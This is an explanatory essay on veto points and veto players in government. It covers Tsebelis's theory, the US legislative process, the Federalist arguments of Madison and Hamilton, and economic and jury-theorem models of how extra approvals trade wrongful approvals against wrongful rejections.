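# Defenses of veto points as protection against error, haste and tyranny

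## What is a veto point, and what is it supposed to prevent?

A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. Most constitutions contain several, such as a second chamber that must pass the same bill, a president who may refuse to sign it, a court that may strike it down, or a referendum in which voters may reverse it. Defenders say these stages keep governments from making mistakes, acting rashly, and abusing people who lose a vote. Critics reply that the same stages stop good measures just as easily. The dispute dates back at least to Montesquieu and the *Federalist* essays of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

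In this literature, the status quo is the law or state of affairs that continues if nobody decides anything. If last year's budget carries over whenever parliament fails to pass a new one, for example, that budget is the status quo. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of government on that definition in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). Veto players are distinct from veto points. The US Senate, for instance, is one veto player with several veto points inside it.

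Vetoes also differ in strength. A supermajority rule, which requires a share of the votes such as three fifths or two thirds, gives a veto to any minority large enough to withhold that share. A suspensive veto allows its holder to delay a decision or force a second vote, but not to stop it for good. Presidents of European republics typically have at most a suspensive veto, as Miller notes in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (2017). Delay can still defeat a bill, however. Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) cites cases in which the British House of Lords, which can only delay bills, held them up until an election came and the government abandoned them.

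### Where a bill can die

The United States is the usual example of a system with many veto points. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's route through the House of Representatives. A member introduces the bill, and the Speaker refers it to a committee. The committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair picks the few that will get attention. The rest expire without a vote when the two-year Congress ends. A chosen bill needs a majority in committee and then a place on the floor schedule, which the majority party's leaders control. They can use a fast procedure that requires the support of two thirds of those voting. Otherwise, they ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the minority nine to four, to write terms for the debate. The House must adopt those terms before it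 can take up the bill and vote on passage.

The Senate has its own committees and chairs, but ending debate is a harder obstacle. No Senate rule allows a simple majority to end debate on a bill. Supporters must file a motion signed by 16 senators, wait two days of session, and win the votes of three fifths of the Senate, usually 60 out of 100, to limit further debate to 30 hours. Withholding those votes is called a filibuster. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters may never reach it. The same obstacle can arise earlier, on the motion to take up the bill. The Senate can move faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent that by objecting.

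Both chambers must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. An enacted law may still be challenged in court.

A bill can pass every earlier stage in Congress and still fail at the last one. In 2025 both chambers unanimously passed a bill to help pay for the Arkansas Valley Conduit, a water pipeline in southeast Colorado. President Trump vetoed it in December, as CBS News reported in *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. On 8 January the House voted 248 to 177 in favor of overriding the veto, which was 58 percent and 36 votes short of the required two thirds, according to the Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 9* (2026). All 177 members who voted to sustain the veto were Republicans.

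Whether this veto did good or harm depends on the merits of the pipeline. In a message printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the president complained that the pipeline's cost had risen from 249 million dollars to 1.3 billion. The bill's Republican sponsor, Lauren Boebert, answered that the veto denied clean drinking water to 50,000 people. If the president was right about the project, the veto prevented a wrongful approval (the adoption of a harmful proposal). If Boebert was right, the veto was a wrongful rejection (the blocking of a beneficial one). Writers on checks and balances call these type I and type II errors, by analogy with statistics. Every veto point reduces the risk of one error by increasing the risk of the other, and the vote count doesn't show which occurred.

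### Where one majority decides

A bill faces far fewer veto points in Britain. The government introduces the important bills, it holds office because its party has a majority in the House of Commons, and party discipline usually secures the votes. Bills still go through committees, readings and a second chamber, but few of these stages involve anyone both able and willing to stop the government. Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), therefore counts one veto player in the United Kingdom and one in Greece, but many in the United States and Italy. A parliamentary system like Italy's has more veto players when it needs a coalition, because each party whose departure would bring down the government can refuse its consent. The important distinction is therefore whether one majority decides or several must agree, which does not match the textbook division between parliamentary and presidential systems.

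Health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland illustrates how much veto points can matter. In 1929 all three countries only subsidised voluntary insurance funds. Politicians in each later proposed similar reforms, and elite private doctors objected. Immergut, in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990), describes each proposal as passing through a chain of decisions, in which opponents look for points where they can block it. Sweden's Social Democratic government had majorities in both houses, so opponents had no such point. It introduced national health insurance and fee regulation, and in 1969 put all hospital doctors on salary. French governments of the Fourth Republic lacked stable majorities, so doctors could win concessions in parliament, though France did eventually adopt national insurance and fee controls. In Switzerland opponents could force a referendum, and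 by 1970 every attempt at national insurance had failed.

The strength of the medical lobby does not explain how much doctors lost in each country. Swedish doctors were scarcer than French or Swiss doctors, and well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association, yet they lost the most. A comparison of three countries cannot rule out every other explanation, but it is evidence against the idea that some groups have a veto simply because of who they are.

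### What one more veto player does

Tsebelis's theory defines the effect of a veto player precisely. In an example where policy runs from 0 to 10, the status quo is 4. Each player has an ideal point and accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to that point. A player whose ideal is 6 is two steps from the status quo and so accepts anything between 4 and 8. A player whose ideal is 5 accepts anything between 4 and 6. If both must agree, policy can move only to somewhere between 4 and 6.

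If a third player at 2 also has a veto, nothing can pass, because this player accepts only changes to the left of 4 and the other two accept only changes to the right. If the third player is at 5.5 instead, the extra veto makes no difference, because this player accepts everything between 4 and 7, which includes every change the other two could agree on.

| Status quo | Veto players' ideal points | What each accepts | What all accept |
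|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 and 6 | 4–6; 4–8 | 4–6 |
| 4 | 2, 5 and 6 | 0–4; 4–6; 4–8 | nothing |
| 4 | 5, 5.5 and 6 | 4–6; 4–7; 4–8 | 4–6 |
| 9 | 2, 5, 5.5 and 6 | 0–9; 1–9; 2–9; 3–9 | 3–9 |

(The endpoints do not count as acceptable, since there at least one player gains nothing.)

Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of possible changes or leaves it the same. A change needs the agreement of every veto player, so any change that could pass with the added player could also have passed without it.

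Tsebelis calls a new veto player "absorbed" if the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo stays the same. His absorption rule holds that a newcomer whose ideal policy lies between those of existing veto players is always absorbed, wherever the status quo is. To see why, suppose all the existing players prefer some change to the status quo and the newcomer does not. The existing players' ideals then all lie on one side of the point halfway between the change and the status quo, while the newcomer's lies on the other side or at that point. The newcomer's ideal therefore can't be between theirs. The same reasoning works with two or more dimensions of policy, with a line or plane in place of the halfway point.

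The last row of the table matters most for the defense of vetoes. With the status quo at 9, all four players want to move left and can agree on anything between 3 and 9, so their vetoes do not protect the status quo. Four vetoes lock it in place only when it lies between the players, so that some want to move it one way and some the other. When it lies outside their range, the player nearest to it still limits how far the change can go. One can therefore tell little from the number of veto players without knowing where they stand and where the law stands now.

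Real legislatures are less fixed than points on a line, because a chamber that votes by majority can assemble different majorities for different bills. Tsebelis shows that small changes can then pass even when the status quo lies between the players. He uses this to explain why President Clinton's large health plan failed in the 1990s while modest measures later passed. The law also depends on who makes the proposal, even when the vetoes are the same. If the players are at 5 and 6 and the status quo is at 4, the player at 5 can propose 5 and get it, while the player at 6 can get something just short of 6.

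A veto can also have an effect without being used. Suppose the legislature's ideal is 6, the president's is 4.5, and the status quo is again 4. The president accepts anything between 4 and 5. If the legislature passes its favourite bill, at 6, the president vetoes it and policy stays at 4, which is what Miller's model predicts for actors who do not look ahead. A legislature that looks ahead passes a bill just short of 5, and the president signs it. The number of vetoes cast is therefore a poor measure of their effect.

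The Senate's current dispute over the filibuster illustrates absorption, and shows how an election can make a previously idle veto point decisive without any change in the rules. In August 2026 President Trump was pressing Republican senators, then in the majority, to abolish the filibuster and pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Because the president wanted the bill, the obstacle was the 60-vote requirement. From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 seats, as Greene reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), and some of them now want reform. But Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that even sweeping changes might have no effect until 2029, because the president can veto what a Democratic majority passes. To the extent that he and Republican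 senators object to the same bills, his veto makes their filibuster redundant.

The European Community's experience seems to support Tsebelis's theory. Under the Single European Act of 1987, governments gave up the custom of unanimity on many questions and began to decide by qualified majority, and they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. But they also wanted the single market, so the voting rule doesn't fully explain their progress. A finding from the United States is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 1991, the political scientist David Mayhew found that the country had passed about as many significant laws when different parties held Congress and the presidency as when one party held both. Tsebelis answers that the filibuster forces bipartisan deals in either situation. That is plausible, but he offered this explanation after Mayhew's finding,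 so it was not a prediction.

Applying the theory also takes judgement. Ganghof (2003) accepts the basic idea that people with a veto will use it in their own interest, but sees difficulties in deciding who counts as a veto player, treating very different players as equivalent, and finding out what they want. Governments can also sometimes get around a formal veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing French government, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

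### Five separate defenses

None of this makes vetoes good or bad. Tsebelis considers it almost a tautology that people who like the status quo will like stability and people who dislike it will not, and is surprised at how often writers forget this. Abolishing veto points is hardly an option either. *Veto points and democratic theory*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about judicial review, observes that contemporary democracies invariably seem to have them, and concludes that the useful question is what makes some veto points more democratic than others. A defender therefore has to name the harm that a particular veto prevents. There are at least five possible harms, and evidence that a veto prevents one is seldom evidence that it prevents another.

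The first claim is that veto points prevent error, because a second or third look catches harmful proposals. Supporting this claim takes more than a long list of bad bills that died in committee. One has to know how often reviewers judge correctly, whether they judge independently of one another, and how many good proposals they stop.

Haste is a different complaint from error, since a hurried decision may still turn out well and taking longer doesn't guarantee a good one. A defender must show that people learn something or cool down during the delay, and that this benefit outweighs the harm of waiting. A suspensive veto, which can delay a decision but not block it permanently, would be enough for this purpose.

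A temporary power to delay would not be enough to protect minorities, who need a lasting power to refuse. But the Senate's 60-vote rule gives that power to any 41 senators, regardless of their views or whom they represent. Judging whether vetoes protect minorities therefore requires evidence about which minorities actually hold them and what they have used them for.

Veto points are also meant to prevent capture, in which an organised interest bends public decisions to serve itself. More veto points mean more people whom a lobby must win over to get a law passed, but also more places where it can block a law it dislikes. The Swiss doctors Immergut describes needed only to block. Which effect is larger may well depend on whether the lobby is trying to gain a privilege or keep one.

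Tyranny is the gravest of the five and the hardest to test. The other defenses assume that a government will comply when it loses a vote or a court case. A would-be autocrat may ignore the veto or replace the people who hold it, so evidence has to come from countries where someone has tried to do this.

Critics make the same objection to all five, that so many actors can block decisions that government can no longer act on behalf of the public as a whole. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word "vetocracy" for such a system. In a vetocracy, they argue, problems go unsolved, bad laws stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and those who benefit from the status quo have the advantage.

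## What did Madison and Hamilton argue?

The best-known defense of veto points is *The Federalist*, a series of 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published between October 1787 and May 1788, while the American states were deciding whether to ratify the proposed Constitution. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, describes the essays as political documents meant to convince the people of New York. The three men therefore had a motive to present every check in the draft as wise, including those the drafters had accepted only as compromises. Hamilton and Madison each claimed to have written numbers 51, 58, 62 and 63, which scholars generally attribute to Madison.

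Both men drew on the French philosopher Montesquieu. The founders cited him more than any other thinker, according to a count by the scholar Donald Lutz mentioned in the National Constitution Center's *Montesquieu and the Constitution*. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu held that anyone with power tends to abuse it, and that a constitution should therefore set one power to check another. If the same body both made the laws and carried them out, it could make tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. He also distinguished a power of resolving, the right to make or amend a decision, from a power of rejecting, or veto, the right to annul someone else's decision.

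Montesquieu did not think that having several bodies was enough. Venice had separate councils to legislate, execute the laws and judge, but their members all came from the same nobility, so he considered them almost a single power. Tsebelis's absorption rule formalizes a similar idea.

### A large republic against majority factions

Montesquieu also believed that a republic had to be small, because in a large one the public good gives way to a thousand private interests. Opponents of the Constitution cited him against it, as Liberty Fund's guide to the *Federalist* notes. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) replied that a large republic is safer than a small one.

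Madison's argument starts from faction, which he defines as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by some passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He sees no acceptable way to remove its causes. A government could abolish the liberty that lets factions form, but he thinks that would be worse than faction itself. It can't give everyone the same opinions, because people reason differently and own unequal amounts of property. He considers property the most common source of faction, and conflicts over it make legislators judges in their own case. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, creditors and debtors are deciding their own dispute, and the more numerous side will probably win whether or not it is right.

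Madison therefore turns to controlling the effects of faction. A minority faction worries him little, since the majority can vote it down. A majority faction can use its votes to oppress others, and his remedy is a large country. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If such a motive does exist, people spread over a wide territory will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together. People with dishonest aims also distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number who must agree. A craze for paper money or for cancelling debts would therefore be less likely to take over the Union than a single state.

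Madison expects the variety of interests to stop an oppressive majority from forming, so his argument doesn't rely on a veto. But groups can bargain to form such a majority. If a country contains three groups of equal size, any two can agree to tax the third, and they can do so openly, without the secrecy that Madison thinks breeds distrust. Madison is also not worried about minority factions, because the majority can vote them down. It can no longer do so when a minority has a veto and is defending a privilege it already has.

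### Why written limits fail

Opponents also complained that the Constitution blended powers that ought to stay separate. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, agreed that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands, even elected ones, is the definition of tyranny. But he read Montesquieu as objecting only when whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another. In Britain, Montesquieu's model, the king could veto any law but could not make one alone. Madison's reading therefore allows a presidential veto, which a strict separation of powers would forbid because it gives the president a share in lawmaking.

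*The Federalist 48* (Madison, 1788) explains why the branches need such a share in each other's business. Most state constitutions described the limits of each branch in writing and trusted everyone to respect them. Madison called these limits "parchment barriers" and argued that legislatures were overrunning them. He cited Virginia, where Thomas Jefferson had complained that the legislature decided cases that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. He also cited Pennsylvania, where an official council reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, changed the judges' fixed salaries, and passed many laws without first printing them for the public as the constitution required.

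Two states are a small sample, and Jefferson had been governor, so he was speaking for the branch that had lost power. The Pennsylvania council also found that the executive had often breached the constitution. Madison explained away most of these breaches as necessities of war or as what the legislature wanted. Still, the cases support his narrower claim that a written limit may fail when nobody has the power to enforce it.

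Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, proposed to give the people in each branch both the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who wants to keep the powers of the office will use the veto to resist a legislature that tries to take them, and needs no special virtue to do so. This works only if the branches do not depend on one another for jobs or pay, so the Constitution forbids Congress to change a president's salary during the term. It also works only if officeholders care more about their own branch than about allies in other branches, which political parties make less certain.

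Madison thought the legislature was the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers elected in different ways. He also wanted to strengthen the executive, but he had doubts about giving it an absolute veto, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Madison separated two dangers that later defenders of vetoes often merge. He relied on divided powers to protect the people from their rulers, and he again relied on the variety of interests in a large country to protect one part of society from another. He thought an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king, would be a precarious alternative for this second purpose, because it might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. *The Federalist 51* therefore supports vetoes better as a defense against tyrannical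 rulers than as a defense of minorities.

### The Senate as a brake

Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 62* that with a second chamber, a scheme to seize power would need the agreement of two bodies, when corrupting one might otherwise be enough. He thought this protection would be stronger if the chambers differed more, so he wanted them to be as unlike as cooperation allows. He also expected a smaller chamber with longer terms to be steadier than a large assembly, and its members to have time to learn about lawmaking. He blamed the blunders of American governments mostly on ignorance, and cited as proof the many laws that legislatures had passed to repeal, explain or amend their earlier ones.

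Most of the essay's detail is about unstable law. Madison reported that each state election replaced about half of the representatives, and that policy changed with them. He argued that foreign governments lose respect for a country that keeps changing its policies, and take advantage of it. Citizens cannot obey laws that are too long to read or that change before they learn them. Merchants and farmers will not invest in a venture that next year's law may forbid. Each new rule on trade or taxes also lets the rich and well-informed, who watch for changes, profit at everyone else's expense. In the end, people stop respecting the government.

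Madison (1788) made the case against haste in the next essay, *The Federalist 63*. The public may demand something in a moment of passion, or because interested men have misled it, and regret it afterwards. Madison wanted the Senate to hold up such measures until people had time to reconsider. He thought a large territory made these episodes rarer, but admitted that it can also make them last longer, since false information takes longer to correct. He insisted that the community's "cool and deliberate sense" should prevail in the end.

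That argument supports a suspensive veto, but the Constitution gave the Senate an absolute one, so it can block a bill from the House of Representatives indefinitely. Madison expected the Senate to yield to sustained public pressure, as the British House of Lords had yielded to the Commons. In *The Federalist 58* (1788) he wrote that the House could also force it to yield by withholding money from the government. But senators serve six years and only a third face election at a time, so a determined public needs at least two elections to replace most of them. Until then, the Senate can keep blocking a bill that the public still wants after calm deliberation.

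Madison's historical evidence is also thin. He knew of only three long-lived republics, Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and all had a senate. He did not count the senates of short-lived republics. His example of a people without such a safeguard was Athens, which condemned citizens to death one day and put up statues to them the next. But the same essay describes an elected Athenian assembly of several hundred members that alone could propose laws to the people. It could block a law by not proposing it, so Athens did have a veto point. Madison could answer that the assembly's members served only a year and so lacked the steadiness of a senate.

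Montesquieu praised the constitutions of Rome and Athens for another way of allowing second thoughts. A senate's decree had the force of law for a year and became permanent only if the people then approved it. Under that rule the government can act at once, but the measure lapses unless the people still want it after trying it.

### A few good laws for many bad ones

Hamilton (1788) argued in *The Federalist 73* that the president's veto has two purposes, to let presidents defend their office against Congress and to add a safeguard against bad laws. He thought the veto was justified even if, as critics complained, one person is unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature. Legislatures make mistakes, and a further examination by someone in a different position may catch some of them.

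Hamilton then took up the harder objection, that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones. He accepted this, but thought that preventing a number of bad laws would amply make up for the loss of "a few good laws". He went further and said that any institution that restrains lawmaking and keeps things as they are will probably do more good than harm, which implies that even a veto that struck bills at random would be an improvement.

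An example shows what the claim requires. Suppose a legislature passes 100 bills, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad, and a good law helps as much as a bad one hurts. A veto that strikes one bill in ten at random stops seven good laws and three bad ones, for a net loss equal to four good laws. The random veto would do more good than harm if more than half of the bills were bad. It would also do so in this example if every change in the law did harm of its own equal to more than 40% of a good law's benefit. The result also depends on the existing law. If that law is so poor that each good bill would do five times as much good as a bad one does harm, the veto blocks 35 units of benefit to avoid 3 units of harm.

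Hamilton's trade therefore rests on three premises: bad bills are common, instability is itself harmful, and existing law is tolerable.

Madison's evidence for the first claim is the many laws that were repealed or amended. A repeal suggests that one of two legislatures was wrong, but it doesn't show which. An amendment may only adapt a sound law to new conditions. These laws also came from state legislatures with rapid turnover. If the Senate works as Madison hoped, fewer bad bills will reach the president, which weakens the case for a further veto.

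The second premise is the strongest. Madison plausibly argued that a merchant will not invest under changeable laws, but the harm comes from frequent and unpredictable reversals, and a reform that lasts for decades unsettles people only once. Longer terms of office would reduce turnover without stopping any particular bill. Deadlock can also lose a country respect abroad. Hamilton (1787), in *The Federalist 22*, complained that foreign nations would not make valuable trade treaties with the United States because its Congress had no power to regulate commerce. He recalled a British minister advising Parliament to wait and see whether the American government would become more consistent.

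Hamilton's writing is the best evidence against the third premise. *The Federalist 22* warns of how much harm can come from "keeping affairs in the same unfavorable posture", which is nearly the reverse of what he wrote about the veto three months later. The series argues that the existing situation was intolerable and needed urgent change. For enslaved people it was intolerable in a way that the argument leaves out.

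The first and third premises also conflict. If legislatures pass many bad laws, then many of the existing laws, which earlier legislatures passed, must be bad, and some of the bills that a veto stops would have repaired them. Hamilton could partly avoid this problem in 1788, because the new Congress had not yet met and there were no federal statutes under the Constitution to repair, but the problem grows as statutes accumulate.

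The case for a veto depends less on these premises if the veto mostly stops bad bills, and Hamilton gave reasons to expect that it would. He thought a president would hesitate to defy Congress and so would veto only in clear cases, and he noted that British kings had not used their veto for a long time. He also expected the threat of a veto to deter Congress from passing bad bills. His one working example was New York, where a council of the governor and senior judges could return bills to the legislature, which could override the council by a two-thirds vote. He reported that the council had used this power freely and often successfully, and had won over some of its fiercest opponents, including Abraham Yates. But he did not say how many good bills the council had stopped, and a council made up mostly of judges may choose differently from a single politician.

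### The vetoes they rejected

Neither man wanted a weak government. In the opening essay of *The Federalist Papers*, Hamilton called vigorous government essential to the security of liberty, and in *The Federalist 22* he attacked a system with too many ways to block decisions. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, each state had one vote in Congress and the most important resolutions needed nine votes out of thirteen, so an absent state had the same effect as one that voted no. Hamilton wrote that a rule requiring more than a majority always gives a minority a veto, and that what looks like a remedy is "in reality a poison". He said that states with about a sixtieth of the Union's population had several times brought Congress to a halt.

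Hamilton compared the Confederation Congress to the Polish Diet, where a single member's vote could stop all business under a rule called the liberum veto. Montesquieu had already written that Poland's laws aimed at the independence of each individual and produced the oppression of all. Neither writer gave any history of the rule, so both used Poland more as a byword for bad government than as evidence.

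Hamilton's reasoning about minority vetoes does not depend on the Polish example. He argued that in an emergency the government has to do something, so the majority must accept the minority's terms. A minority that can only refuse can therefore end up directing policy. A minority is also cheaper to bribe than a majority. If a foreign power wants to stop the thirteen states from making peace, it must win over five states when peace needs nine votes, but seven states when peace needs only seven. Hamilton did not add that requiring nine votes also makes it more expensive to buy the passage of a harmful measure. The Constitution did not fully follow his advice, since it requires two thirds of the senators present to approve any treaty, including a peace treaty.

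Madison reached a similar conclusion about the House of Representatives. Some critics wanted to require more than a majority of members for a quorum, and more than a majority of those present for a decision. In *The Federalist 58* he granted that such rules might shield some interests and obstruct hasty measures. He rejected them because the minority would rule whenever justice required a new law. A minority could use its veto to escape its fair share of a burden, or to extract favors in an emergency. A larger quorum would also encourage members to walk out to stop business, a practice he thought could ruin popular government.

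Madison and Hamilton defended requiring several different bodies to agree, each deciding by majority. Under that arrangement, a bill can fail because most senators oppose it, but a minority of senators cannot stop it. Their defense therefore does not cover the modern filibuster.

The president's veto fits the pattern less well. Hamilton preferred a veto that Congress can override to an absolute one, partly because it makes the outcome depend on the views of many legislators. He wrote that a veto would stand only if more than a third of each house agreed with the president, but more than a third of either house is enough, because an override needs two thirds of both. A president with the support of 34 of today's 100 senators can therefore defeat the rest of Congress. This power is much weaker than an absolute veto, but it still lets a minority of legislators prevail.

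Even majority rule within each chamber can give a minority of the population a veto. *The Federalist 22* objected to equal votes for the states because seven of the thirteen, a majority, held less than a third of the people. The Constitution kept equal votes in the Senate. Madison defended this in *The Federalist 62* mainly as a compromise, a "lesser evil" that the large states had to accept if they wanted a union. He acknowledged the extra check might sometimes do harm, but hoped it would be useful because he thought American governments made too many laws.

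## Does requiring more approvals reduce mistakes?

Hamilton defended the president's veto partly by arguing that another review of a bill would catch some of the legislature's mistakes. Economists have since worked out when catching those mistakes is worth blocking some good bills. In most of their models, the reviewers share the same goal and disagree only because each can misjudge a proposal, whereas Tsebelis's veto players want different things.

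In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising reviewers. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. An inventor looking for a loan faces a polyarchy, because if one bank refuses she can try another. A bill in Congress faces something closer to a hierarchy, since it fails if either chamber rejects it.

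### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, they will pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good proposals and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad ones.

| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
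| All of three must approve | 51% | 3% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Any one of three may approve | 99% | 66% |
| At least two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Each extra approval therefore reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful rejections. To compare the two, suppose approving a good proposal brings a benefit of 1 and approving a bad one does harm c. Requiring a second approval blocks another 16 percentage points of the good proposals and 21 points of the bad ones, so it is worthwhile if c is more than 16/21, or about 0.76. A third blocks another 12.8 points of the good proposals and 6.3 of the bad, so it is worthwhile only if c is more than about 2. For a fourth, c must be more than about 5.4. The threshold rises because earlier reviewers have already rejected most of the bad proposals. After two approvals, 88% of the surviving proposals are good, so another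 reviewer has many more chances to reject a good proposal than to stop a bad one.

The quality of the original proposals matters just as much. If 80% of them are good instead of half, a second approval is worth adding only when a bad proposal does more than about three times as much harm as a good one does good. If only 20% are good, it is worth adding when the harm is more than about 0.19 times the benefit.

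An organisation could instead use its second reviewer to give rejected proposals another chance. That gains 16 points of good proposals and lets in 21 points of bad ones, the reverse of the trade above. When c is below 0.76, a second route to approval is therefore better than a veto. The case for more approvals is strongest where bad decisions do far more harm than good ones do good, as may happen when a decision is irreversible. A polyarchy is dangerous in such cases because each additional person who can approve a proposal alone makes a bad one more likely to pass. Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse.

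Reviewing also takes time and money. If c is 1, the second required approval in this example adds only 0.025 per proposal, or a fortieth of the value of a good one, and the review could easily cost more than that. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz included such costs when they worked out the best number of reviewers and level of consensus to require.

### More judges or more vetoes?

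Unlike the other rules in the table, the majority of three in the last row approves more good proposals than a single reviewer does and fewer bad ones. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With the same reviewers, a majority of eleven approves 99% of good proposals and 8% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than requiring two reviewers to agree.

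However, certainty would require an unlimited number of reviewers. An engineering theorem shows that one can build a perfectly reliable system out of unreliable parts, but Sah (1991) notes in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that this requires infinitely many parts, which an economist would expect to cost an infinite amount.

A veto blocks fewer good proposals when the body that holds it judges well. Suppose a proposal must win a majority in each of two chambers of eleven of these reviewers. Together the chambers approve 98% of good proposals and 0.6% of bad ones, so adding the second chamber does more good than harm whenever c is more than about 0.16. This seems to support Madison and Hamilton, who wanted several bodies that each decide by majority.

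But a single assembly of the same 22 people would do better still if it required 13 votes, approving 99.4% of good proposals and 0.4% of bad ones. Two separate chambers waste information because they don't pool their votes, so a bill that wins 11 to 0 in one and loses 5 to 6 in the other fails even though 16 of the 22 members support it. Anyone who defends a second chamber on grounds of accuracy therefore needs a reason to think that separating the members improves their judgement.

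### Reviewers who are not independent

People who deliberate together may make the same mistakes. James Wilson, a framer of the Constitution, defended two chambers on similar grounds when Pennsylvania was considering a second one. Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism* describes his argument as a version of the adage that two heads are better than one, which depends on the chambers deliberating out of each other's hearing.

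In the example, a second approval helped only because the reviewers judged independently. If all reviewers rely on the same report and read it the same way, they approve the same proposals, so a rule requiring any number of approvals still passes 80% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones. If the second reviewer judges independently half the time and otherwise copies the first, the two approve 72% of the good proposals and 19.5% of the bad ones, so the second approval has half the effect it would have with full independence.

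Shared blind spots can be worse than copying. Suppose a quarter of bad proposals have a flaw that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer approves all of those and about 7% of the other bad ones. Each reviewer still approves 30% of bad proposals overall, but two together now approve 25% instead of 9%. If their mistakes about good proposals are still independent, the second approval blocks as many good proposals as before. A second approval is now worth requiring only if the harm from a bad proposal is more than 3.4 times the benefit of a good one.

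Reviewers may also take less care because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If two reviewers each become lax enough to approve 89% of good proposals and 55% of bad ones, together they approve 79% of the good and 30% of the bad, almost the same as one careful reviewer. Hamilton, by contrast, expected the prospect of a veto to make Congress more careful. Testa, in *Bicameralism*, a survey of research on two-chamber legislatures, likewise notes that a first chamber has an incentive to write better bills if it wants the second to pass them. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger may depend on whether a rejection embarrasses the people who approved the bill first.

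Many bills also die without any judgement of their merits. Testa reports that a large proportion of the bills that start in one chamber never come up in the other. In the example, if a second chamber runs out of time and randomly drops half the bills it receives, 40% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones survive. Dropping bills this way helps only if c is more than about 2.7, which is when the bills the first chamber approves do more harm than good on average.

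Agreement can be a reason for suspicion. If someone may have bribed or intimidated a whole court, a unanimous verdict doesn't show whether the judges decided honestly. *When Consensus Acquits* uses this reasoning to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, that acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. When judges may be under common pressure, their votes to convict are more credible evidence of guilt if at least one judge dissents.

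### Why unanimous juries can convict more innocent people

A jury that must be unanimous to convict needs twelve approvals, and people usually defend this rule as a protection for the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that the rule can make convicting an innocent defendant more likely if jurors vote strategically, meaning that they consider when their vote will matter. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, in that case, eleven other people found the evidence convincing and are probably right, and so vote to convict despite the doubt.

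Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example all want the best result, and c is 1, so the two kinds of error matter equally. With two reviewers, one who has an unfavourable impression can work out that the proposal has a 43% chance of being good if the other approves, and should therefore reject it. Both vote honestly, and together they approve 64% of good proposals and 9.0% of bad ones.

If one of three reviewers has an unfavourable impression of a proposal, that reviewer's vote matters only if the other two approve. If those two are voting honestly, the proposal then has a 67% chance of being good, so the reviewer does better to approve it. But if everyone reasons this way, approvals are no longer strong evidence that a proposal is good. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can gain by changing strategy, each approves about 22% of the proposals that look bad to them. The group then approves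 60% of good proposals and 9.2% of bad ones. Both errors are more common than with two reviewers. With twelve reviewers, the group approves 60% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones.

The increase from 9% to 15% illustrates Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that a larger unanimous jury can convict innocent people more often. As a jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls to zero if conviction requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, but not if it requires unanimity. This is because, without a unanimity requirement, a juror's vote matters when the others are divided, which tells the juror less about whether the defendant is guilty.

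This result may not hold when jurors can do more than cast one secret vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly. Jurors who can compare impressions before the vote don't need to infer them from how the others might vote. If a divided jury leads to a mistrial, acquittal also requires unanimity, so one juror's vote can matter whether the others favour acquittal or conviction. When jurors vote honestly under these conditions, unanimity produces fewer mistakes than any other voting rule.

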